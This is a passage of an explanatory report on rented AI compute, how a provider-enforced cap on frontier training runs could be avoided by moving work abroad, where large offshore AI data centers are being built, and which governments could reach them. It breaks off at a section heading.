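# Offshore data centers and jurisdictional arbitrage in rented AI compute

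## Rented AI compute and how a training cap could be avoided abroad

Offshore AI compute is computing power that an AI developer uses outside its own country, usually by renting it over the internet. It interests regulators because the largest models need so much computing power. A frontier training run, the computation that produces a model at or near the largest scale anyone has attempted, uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, and few companies can supply that many in one place. A government that wants to limit such runs can therefore order the cloud companies under its authority to report or refuse very large jobs. The developer may then look for the same computing power in another country. Whether that works depends on who owns and runs the machines there, and which of those companies the first government can still give orders to.

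### The parties to a rented cluster

Renting compute means buying time on machines that another company houses and maintains. The customer connects remotely, loads its own software and data, and pays by the chip-hour or reserves a block of machines for days or months. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the provider also supplies the power, cooling and network, and ordinarily cannot look at the customer's code or data.

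Large public clouds, which are open to any paying customer, divide their capacity into regions, each a group of linked data centers near a named city. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that a developer must pick the region that will host its work. A company may also own a private cluster, and either train its own models there or rent the machines to another firm.

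An important difference for enforcement is that a provider can shut off a rented chip at any time, whereas a government cannot call back a chip once a seller has exported it, as Egan and Heim (2023) observe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

Up to seven parties can stand behind a single cluster, and each may come from a different country.

| Party | What it contributes | What it could do about a training run |
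|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The site | Very little while the lease lasts |
| Building operator | Space, power and cooling; under colocation, the customers install their own machines | Cut the power, usually without knowing what the machines compute |
| Chip owner | The processors, which it may lease to a cloud seller | End the lease |
| Cloud seller | Remote access to the chips | Measure the use and suspend the account |
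| Reseller | Access that it buys from a cloud seller and sells on | Identify a customer whom the cloud seller may never meet |
| Tenant | The model, the data and the money | Start, stop or move the job |
| Ultimate parent | Control of the tenant, or of an operator, from the top of the ownership chain | Give orders to its subsidiaries |

One company often fills several of these roles. Google, for instance, builds data centers and trains its own models in them. When different companies fill them, the word "operator" can be unclear. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a company that either runs a data center or sells cloud services from it. Such a company may own neither the building nor the chips, and it may be headquartered in a different country from the facility.

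The tenant can be the hardest party to identify. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became known only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

### How a provider-enforced cap works

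A provider-enforced cap is a legal limit on the size of training runs, which cloud companies must enforce on their customers. It is modeled on know-your-customer rules in banking, which require a bank to identify a client before moving the client's money.

The law first has to set a size threshold. Egan and Heim would define it as a total number of operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications), because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. They would also have the government revise the threshold periodically as training becomes more efficient. The usual figure in the literature is 10²⁶ operations, which comes from Executive Order 14110. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

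Next, the provider establishes who the customer is. It already holds names, billing addresses and internet addresses, but a customer can fake much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's ultimate owner. No cloud company could afford to do this for all its users, but it is practical for the few who ask for enough chips to train a frontier model.

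The provider then has to judge what the machines are doing. A request for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network suggests training, as do steady chip use, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the outside internet once the job is running. Researchers using one public dataset built software that told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in a commercial data center. Most researchers in this field ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. A job's size is easier to establish than its type, because the provider can calculate an upper limit from the bill alone.

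Under a reporting rule, the provider tells the government about a run above the threshold and lets it proceed. Under a cap, the provider withholds the chips until the developer shows it has approval, or halts the job when its running total of compute reaches the limit. Executive Order 14110 called for providers only to report, and only on foreign customers. Requiring providers to refuse service was still a proposal in 2024, when Heim and colleagues found no explicit US authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model merely because someone might misuse it later.

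A developer could evade such a cap without going abroad by dividing a run among several providers or accounts. To catch this, providers would have to compare records and watch the rate of use as well as the total. If the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, or close partners, both stand to gain from a false report. Lu (2025) writes in *Compute Monitoring* that in the United States, monitoring raises First and Fourth Amendment concerns if it requires access to encrypted user data or forces providers to build a way to decrypt it. This objection applies less to a cap on size alone, because a first estimate of a run's size needs only billing records.

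### The size of a training run

The estimate rests on one multiplication:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the job achieves. It always falls short of 100 percent, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, and takes 989 trillion operations per second as the peak speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that came to market in 2023. For 10,000 of these chips at 40 percent utilization over 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, the sum is:

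10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

That is a little under a third of 10²⁶. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to run the same cluster for about 293 days, some 32,500 chips for 90 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer, once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The run in the example is about three times that threshold but well below the American one.

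A provider cannot tell the utilization from the bill, but it can calculate an upper limit by assuming 100 percent. At that rate, the 10,000 chips would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days using 16-bit numbers. This is below the 10²⁶ threshold, so the provider could clear a 16-bit job without looking at it. But an H100 runs roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever the precision. The upper limit for an 8-bit job is therefore about 1.5 × 10²⁶, so a provider that doesn't know the precision cannot rule out a run above the threshold.

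Published estimates of the number of chips needed differ partly because they use different peak speeds. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would require around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, which implies a peak of roughly 630 trillion operations per second per chip. With the Commission's peak speed, the formula gives about 38,000 chips.

Developers can also estimate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. A cloud company generally cannot use this method because it sees neither number. It also cannot easily apply the finer distinctions in the European Commission guidelines, which exclude failed experiments and safety tests but include the computation that generates private synthetic training data.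 A provider's count is therefore an upper limit on the training computation the customer did on those machines, and it omits whatever the customer did elsewhere.

### Four routes abroad

Jurisdictional arbitrage is placing an activity under a different government's law to avoid a rule, which can be done without breaking any law. For example, a developer practices arbitrage by training openly in a country without a cap, whereas disguising a large run as several small ones is evasion. Leakage is the share of the restricted activity that moves outside the restricting state. If a cap blocks ten runs at home and four of them take place abroad, leakage is 40 percent. Measuring leakage requires some guessing about what would have happened without the cap, because a run that would have gone abroad anyway for cheap electricity does not count.

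The easiest way for a developer to move a training run abroad is to keep the same cloud company and pick one of its foreign regions. Only the data center and the host government change. The capping state can still reach the run if its rule applies to the company wherever it operates, but not if the rule covers only data centers on the state's own soil. International law recognizes a state's authority over its own companies abroad, though Richardson and colleagues caution that a claim of jurisdiction is not the same as control, which also depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

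A developer can also rent from a foreign-owned cloud. The company that measures the developer's use and can suspend its account is then headquartered abroad, and the state imposing the cap may have no power over it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that even when a state's laws cover infrastructure abroad, enforcement can be difficult and other states may contest it.

If no existing cloud has enough chips to spare, someone can build a new foreign site for the developer. The capping state's reach then depends on who fills the roles in the table above. If a cloud company from the capping state runs the site, the state has the same reach over it as over that company's other foreign regions. If a local operator runs the site with its own chips, a cap that binds only the capping state's providers doesn't cover it.

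In all these cases the developer stays at home, where a rule addressed directly to it would still apply. To avoid such a rule too, the developer itself would have to relocate. Opening a foreign subsidiary would not be enough, because the ultimate parent would remain under the home government's law. The company would have to move its headquarters and probably many of its staff, which would cost far more than changing a cloud region.

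A training cap tied to the cloud company covers that company's data centers abroad, but it may miss foreign-owned clouds, purpose-built foreign sites and developers that move abroad.

### Two opposed claims

One view is that a national cap would merely move training abroad. Heim and colleagues, who favor oversight through cloud companies, argue against one country acting alone. Customers already use data centers remotely, and the large providers already have sites in many countries, so business could shift to places with lighter rules. The stricter country would lose market share and visibility into what developers are doing. The riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave, and some governments might even try to attract them, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinational companies. They argue from incentives and analogy, and do not estimate how much training would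 move.

The contrary view is that frontier training is too large, and too dependent on a few suppliers, to move abroad. In the same 2024 paper, Heim and colleagues wrote that training a large system required chips in one physical location, and that a handful of companies dominated the provision of compute. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Lehdonvirta and colleagues trace it from Nvidia, the leading designer, to TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates manufacturing, and to ASML in the Netherlands, at the time the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. A country offering a way around the cap would still have to buy from these companies.

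The two views are less contradictory than they look, because dependence on a few suppliers prevents developers from moving abroad only if those suppliers refuse to sell to them there. Suppliers have no commercial reason to refuse, and a cap that binds only cloud companies does not give them one. Size is a separate obstacle, even without government action. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place cannot use spare machines spread across a dozen countries instead, so how much training could move abroad in the short run depends on how many large foreign clusters already exist and who operates them.

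## Where offshore AI data centers are being built, and by whom

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had about a tenth, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing. Since then companies have built a few very large sites elsewhere, including one in Malaysia that now ranks fifth in the world by electrical power. But most of the capacity that governments and companies have announced for the Gulf and Southeast Asia does not exist yet, and it is often hard to find out who owns the chips already installed there.

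### The world distribution

The 2025 count comes from a list of known clusters that Epoch AI estimates covers only 10 to 20 percent of global performance. Each cluster is counted in the country where it is located, even if its users are elsewhere. China's share is especially uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little information about China's systems is public.

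Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent or so in all other countries. That 18 percent is not comparable to the 10 percent in the earlier count, because the earlier count covers known clusters at a single moment and the newer one adds up chips over several years.

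Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. National totals also don't show which site holds the chips, or who owns or rents them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that figure combines what they hold at home and abroad.

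Apart from the United States, few rich countries have much AI computing. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the European Union's share below 5 percent. They write that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. They found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

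Comparisons of individual sites usually use electrical power. Epoch counts IT power, which is the power the computers can draw. A whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more for cooling and other equipment, and companies often don't make clear which figure they are announcing. Epoch also converts each site's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance.

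In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. New Carlisle had the most power, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had the most computing capacity, at between 1.1 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents, depending on the version of Epoch AI's list.

### The United Arab Emirates

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the US announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 GW of data centers near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, is developing the campus, and its subsidiary Khazna is constructing the buildings.

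G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. When they announced the cluster in 2025, they said OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will have enough capacity to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. He was describing chips used to answer users' queries, although the same chips could also train models.

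The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE do not appear to have been running by late October 2026. In May, the Emirati ambassador to Washington said the first chips had arrived and the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A promotional article in June gave the third quarter as the completion date for the first phase (Khaleej Times, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet*, 2026).

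A Khazna executive said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that by August workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside them. The executive said customers would receive capacity before the end of the year. In late October the business adviser Andrea Zanon, writing in The National, still described the 200 MW as expected and thought it unclear how far the work had progressed.

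Reports also disagree about the size of the first phase. Zawya (2026) cited officials who said 500 MW would open before the end of the year. Most other accounts give 200 MW, which fits Khazna's two buildings. Some of the confusion comes from calling both the 200 MW and the whole 1 GW cluster the "first phase". Zanon writes that everything after that cluster is only planned.

The UAE's working capacity is much smaller than its plans. The country's data centers together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which Zanon cites. That is an average of about 340 MW, roughly a third of what Stargate UAE alone would draw at full load. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have cloud infrastructure in the country, and Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion there for 2023 to 2029.

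War has since made the Gulf a riskier place to build. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Reuters found that Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. A Khazna executive said the company's own data centers kept running. In April, however, Iran's armed forces issued a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

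In September Reuters reported, citing four anonymous people familiar with the discussions, that the 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Stargate UAE would go ahead at its original site with some added protection. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan, and G42 said only that work was progressing as planned.

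Splitting the campus would make it less useful for training but would not necessarily rule out a frontier run. At five gigawatts, the full campus would have almost five times the power of New Carlisle, the largest site of 2026, so a fifth of it in one place would roughly match that site. The danger of attack may do more to deter developers from training there. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

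### Saudi Arabia

The main Saudi builder is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It launched in May 2025, and its plans depend heavily on American partners. That month, Nvidia agreed to supply chips for up to 500 MW of data centers over five years, starting with 18,000 of its GB300 chips. The chip designer AMD agreed to a further 500 MW over the same period, and Amazon Web Services and Humain announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion. In November 2025, Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, announced a 500 MW data center with Humain.

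These agreements and targets don't show how many chips Humain has running. The first 18,000 chips would be too few for a frontier training run. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's slightly older GB200 chips in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A 500 MW site for a single developer would be large enough, and the xAI project is the most obvious candidate. A cap on American cloud companies might not cover such a site if Humain operated it.

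### Malaysia

The largest AI data center outside the United States on Epoch AI's list is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. Its developer, DayOne, is based in Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the site has 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $17.9 billion. The estimate is based on satellite and drone images, the cooling equipment visible in them, and company disclosures. It excludes three older buildings on the same campus.

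At 40 percent utilization, 584,000 H100s would take about five days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the former US executive order. In 90 days they would perform about eighteen times that many. These estimates assume that one customer has all the chips and that a fast network connects them, but Epoch's data don't confirm either assumption. Epoch counts neighboring buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network joins them. It lists the owner of the Nusajaya chips as unknown.

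The evidence about Johor's tenants is contradictory. In The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026), several industry and government sources estimated that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90 percent of the state's computing capacity. A source familiar with DayOne told the newspaper that TikTok accounted for less than 40 percent of the company's 2.3 GW of customer bookings and used this space for general-purpose processors, not AI chips. Four of DayOne's five largest customers were non-Asian companies, including Oracle.

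One percentage is a share of Johor's capacity, and the other is a share of DayOne's bookings, most of which must be for space it has yet to fill at Nusajaya or elsewhere. Still, the two are hard to reconcile, because DayOne runs the largest AI site in the state. New US restrictions on supplying computing power to Chinese firms had just made Chinese customers a liability, so anyone close to DayOne had a reason to play down the Chinese share. Neither account shows who uses the AI chips at Nusajaya.

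In November 2026, 55 of the 117 data centers that Malaysia's government had approved were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). About 60 percent of the country's data centers are in Johor, which had none in 2020, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. One Johor business park, where ByteDance is now a tenant, was a textile complex until a few years ago.

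Malaysia's total power figures are a poor measure of how much data center capacity is running. The country's investment minister said all 117 projects would together draw up to about 23.5 GW. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, counted a pipeline of 12.3 GW for which developers had secured electricity. Much of that may still never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators had signed for large amounts of power early to lock in the price, and that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the US restrictions.

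Many of the other sites have American customers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the main clients of the construction companies that Kenanga follows. AirTrunk, a developer linked to the investment firm Blackstone, has more than 420 MW of capacity in Malaysia. The local company YTL rents space to American cloud companies and others, and has built a data center with China's GDS that uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Pacific Forum. Some tenants bring their own hardware. The Malaysian government described one of them, Speedmatrix, as importing its own servers and AI chips. The United States put Speedmatrix on its trade blacklist in November 2026.

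ByteDance has also sought AI chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), the two companies planned about 500 systems with 36,000 B200 chips, costing more than $2.5 billion. A B200 has a little over twice the 16-bit speed of an H100, so at 40 percent utilization the cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. It would have about a seventh of the computing power at Nusajaya.

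Kenanga's analysts think Malaysia could also benefit from restrictions on building data centers in the United States, because they expect some American cloud companies that cannot build fast enough at home to look abroad. A cap on training runs would affect fewer customers, but Malaysia already has the suppliers, sites and power contracts that a move there would require.

### Singapore

Companies buy more AI chips through Singapore than they run there. Notebookcheck notes that Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, which does not show where the goods go. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. The opposite is true of Malaysia, whose imports in Nvidia's quarter to April 2025 were worth about 13 percent of the company's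 sales, yet Nvidia gave no separate figure for the country.

Several companies behind sites elsewhere in the region have their headquarters in Singapore, including Megaspeed, whose affiliate Speedmatrix was importing chips into Malaysia, and DayOne. A Singapore address on an invoice or lease is therefore weak evidence of where a training run would take place.

Singapore's government counted more than 1.4 GW of capacity in over 70 data centers in 2024, an average of about 20 MW each. Most of this capacity serves banks, businesses and ordinary cloud customers. Growth has been slow because Singapore is short of land, water and energy and stopped approving new data centers in 2019, according to The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). Singapore has since begun to allow some new projects, and DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) forecast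 another call for applications in late 2025. But a site with hundreds of megawatts of AI chips would be much easier to build across the border in Johor.

### Indonesia, Thailand, India, Brazil and the Nordic countries

The nearest Indonesian alternative is Batam, an island a short ferry ride from Singapore. DayOne has a site there and has contracted for about 450 MW of grid power for a second campus, according to Converge Digest. That is nearly as much as the computers at Nusajaya can draw, but a power contract is an early step and the second campus is not yet running.

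Thailand and Brazil are further from hosting frontier training. Amazon opened a cloud region in Thailand in 2025, mainly for ordinary business customers. TikTok has announced a large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará, but a video platform needs storage and general-purpose processors as well as AI chips, so the data center's size is little indication of its use for training. The US government evidently considers both countries possible destinations for diverted chips. Since November 2026 it has required licenses to ship advanced chips to Thailand, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, though qualifying US-headquartered firms are exempt.

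In 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub with gigawatt-scale data centers in the Indian port city of Visakhapatnam. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries and ranked India fifth. If projects there took a year less, it would rank second.

Among the Nordic countries, Finland also did well in the model, ranking above India. DayOne aims to build a 560 MW campus outside Helsinki, according to Baxtel, a data center directory. That figure was only a target in January 2026, and it may not refer to IT power. If it does, the campus would exceed the IT power now at Nusajaya. Finland would be less useful for avoiding a cap if the European Union adopted one too.

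### Which sites could hold a frontier training run

Whether a site is large enough depends on when a developer wants to use it. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data center as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. Nusajaya has 40 to 53 percent of Colossus 2's computing power, depending on which of Epoch's figures for Colossus 2 is right. At that growth rate, Nusajaya is six to nine months behind the record. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be about as large as the Abilene site was in December 2025, but Abilene has since quadrupled in size.

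A run of 10²⁶ operations needs much less power than today's largest runs. At Nusajaya's ratio of chips to power, about 26 MW would be enough to complete one in 90 days. Many foreign data centers have that much power, though few use that much for AI chips. Even so, a government that set its cap at 10²⁶ operations would have to worry about far more foreign sites than one that set it at the scale of the largest runs.

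It is also hard to tell what a site is for from its power capacity alone. Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas data centers that answer users' queries work better close to them. Ordinary cloud regions near large cities therefore mostly serve local customers, and their chips may be too few or too scattered for a frontier training run. In the table, a site counts as suitable for such a run if it has several hundred megawatts of AI chips in one place.

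| Site | Running in late 2026 | Under construction or planned | Known or likely users | Could it hold a frontier run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW (estimate) | Part of DayOne's 2.3 GW of bookings | Chip owner unknown; DayOne's customers include TikTok and Oracle | Yes, if one customer controls most of the chips |
| Other Malaysian sites | Most of the country's 55 data centers | 62 more approved projects; 12.3 GW of secured power nationally | ByteDance, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Mostly cloud work and queries; some clusters could exceed 10²⁶ operations |
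| Stargate UAE | None confirmed by late October | 200 MW under construction, 1 GW planned | OpenAI, Oracle, Emirati government and business | Not yet; yes at 1 GW |
| Rest of the UAE-US AI Campus | None | About 4 GW on paper, probably at several sites | Undecided | Depends on the size of each site |
| Existing Emirati data centers | About 340 MW average use in 2025 | Microsoft is expanding | Customers of Microsoft, Amazon and Google | No; mainly cloud work and queries |
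| Humain, Saudi Arabia | No reliable figure | Up to 500 MW each with Nvidia, AMD and xAI | xAI, Amazon | Not yet; a 500 MW site could |
| Singapore | More than 1.4 GW at over 70 sites (2024) | Limited additions | Banks, businesses, cloud customers | No; mainly storage and cloud work |
| Batam, Indonesia | One smaller DayOne site | 450 MW of grid power under contract | Unknown | Not yet |
| Thailand and Brazil | Ordinary cloud regions | TikTok site in Brazil | Businesses, TikTok | No; mainly storage, cloud work and queries |
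| Visakhapatnam, India | None confirmed | Gigawatt-scale plan | Google | Not yet; yes if Google builds it as planned |
| DayOne campus near Helsinki, Finland | None | 560 MW target | Unknown | Not yet |

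## Which governments can reach an offshore data center

More than one government can usually claim authority over an offshore data center. The host country governs what happens on its territory, the operator's home country governs the operator, and the United States claims control over advanced American chips even after they are exported. Only the host can send officials into the building. Other governments have to pressure a company through something it could lose, such as its headquarters, customers or chip supply. The hardest site for the United States to reach would therefore be one that a Chinese company runs on Chinese chips.

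### Grounds for a claim

A state may have the right to make a rule but lack the power to enforce it. The American Society of International Law distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction: a state's ability to apply its law to people or conduct, to bring people before its courts, and to make them comply or punish them if they don't.

The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, lists the grounds on which a state may make rules. A state may regulate conduct, people and property on its own territory, so Malaysia can set rules for any data center in Johor, whoever owns it. A state may also regulate its nationals abroad, including companies, so the United States could forbid Amazon to host an oversized training run in Malaysia. Such a rule is extraterritorial, meaning it applies to conduct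 outside the territory of the state that made it.

A state may also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has a substantial effect within its borders, but this would be hard to apply to a training run. Any harm would come from using the model later, though a government could argue that a dangerous model trained in Abu Dhabi threatens people everywhere. The older Restatement includes intended effects, even if they haven't occurred. The passage of the newer Restatement (Fourth) reprinted in the online casebook H2O mentions only conduct that has such an effect. States may also act against foreigners whose conduct is directed against their security, but a commercial training run rarely is.

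Control over exported chips is one of the strongest practical tools the United States has, although the Restatement's list does not mention where a machine was made. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency, restricted remote access to advanced chips by Chinese companies and some others. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay in the same building with the same operator. Whoever holds the chips may then need a license, whether or not they took part in the original sale. A foreign operator with no American assets could ignore the license requirement but would risk losing access to new chips.

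Enforcement is harder than any of these grounds suggests, because one state's police may not act in another state without its consent. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore expect host states to be better placed than others to impose their rules on AI systems. Richardson and colleagues think the operator's home state could also do a good deal. How much it could do depends on the company, since a fine in the United States matters far more to Microsoft than to an operator with no business there.

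### The CLOUD Act

The best-known American rule of this kind for cloud companies is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. Two years earlier, an appeals court had allowed Microsoft to withhold data stored in Ireland from a US narcotics investigation. The act requires a provider to preserve or disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

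The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that the duty applies to a company of any nationality if a US court has jurisdiction over it. Jurisdiction is easiest to show for a company located in the United States, but a foreign company that does enough business there can also qualify. A cap drafted in the same way might cover a foreign cloud provider that markets its chips to American developers.

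Providers can often comply without involving anyone in the host country, because staff at headquarters can retrieve files from a foreign server. They could usually suspend a customer's account the same way.

The host country's law may forbid what US law requires. When the conflict is over data, the Justice Department expects American courts to weigh both countries' interests. The act also allows the United States to sign agreements in which each country removes legal barriers to the other's orders. The more than 60 parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must likewise be able to demand data that companies in their territory control, wherever it is stored. No comparable treaty requires states to be able to stop a training run.

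The CLOUD Act would be of limited use for enforcing a cap. If exceeding the cap were a crime, investigators could use the act to demand billing records for a suspicious run in a foreign cloud region. But they couldn't use it to collect every customer's records in bulk or to halt a computation, so a cap would need its own statute.

### How much computing American companies run abroad

The reach of such a statute would depend on how many foreign data centers have American operators. Richardson and colleagues estimated this from a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. In 2024 they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases.

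The researchers found existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. For each project, they recorded 26 variables, including cost, owners and the nationality of the companies involved. They used a script to extract further details from the source pages and checked all the data by hand.

The researchers counted well-known cloud companies such as Amazon, Huawei and France's OVH as operators by default, then checked each case and excluded companies that had supplied only money or hardware. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the study uses investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity.

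| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company operating in its own country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

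American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for almost half of the investment, because their projects tend to be much larger. They were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Only five countries had investment from both.

The largest uncertainty comes from the projects with no identified operator. The US share of investment would be 48 percent if American companies ran none of them and 84 percent if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, the US share is about 75 percent. Some of the projects with no identified operator are probably planned data centers that had not yet announced one.

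Investment value is also an imperfect measure of capacity, since construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Asking about "sovereign" projects may have found more government-backed sites than ordinary commercial ones. Richardson and colleagues say foreign companies operated projects that made up about 53 percent of the investment. But this figure seems to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares, and the Chinese share includes Chinese companies operating inside China.

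Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Saudi Arabia's Humain were announced. Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost is a twelfth of the dataset's total value, so a few projects of that size could change the shares considerably.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. They start with the 54 percent that the Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, places on American soil, and add the US operators' share of the rest:

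0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

With the 56 percent share for AI projects, the total is 80 percent. Both sums assume that American companies operate the same share of capacity in China as in other foreign countries, which is unlikely. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 avoid this problem. The United States then had about 75 percent of AI cluster performance, and countries other than China had about 10 percent between them. If American companies operate 56 percent of that 10 percent, the US total is about 81 percent.

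That leaves about 4 percent of the world's AI computing outside China and without a known American operator. That could still be enough for a developer trying to avoid a cap, who needs only one large site.

### Territory, ownership and chips

A country may host data centers that foreign companies own, and data centers owned by its own companies may use foreign chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), therefore examine three levels of control: the AI computing on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. They study nine public cloud companies that together hold about 70 percent of the world market, and find that a country's degree of control varies with the level.

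Territorial control is the most widespread of the three kinds, though only a few dozen countries have it. Deloitte, citing research from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that 34 countries host public AI computing and 24 have chips suitable for training. US and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of all AI computing. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project whose processors they could identify.

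The countries that host AI computing can also change quickly. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues recorded the chips available in 187 regions of six large public clouds. The United Arab Emirates had three regions, none of which offered AI processors. Malaysia had one region, which offered an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. Three years later, Malaysia hosts the very large DayOne Nusajaya site.

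Whether a government can stop a training run also depends on who operates the machines, since a data center's owner may be only a landlord. In the following cases, the United States has a hypothetical training cap that binds American cloud companies, and a developer tries to exceed it abroad.

### An American cloud in Johor

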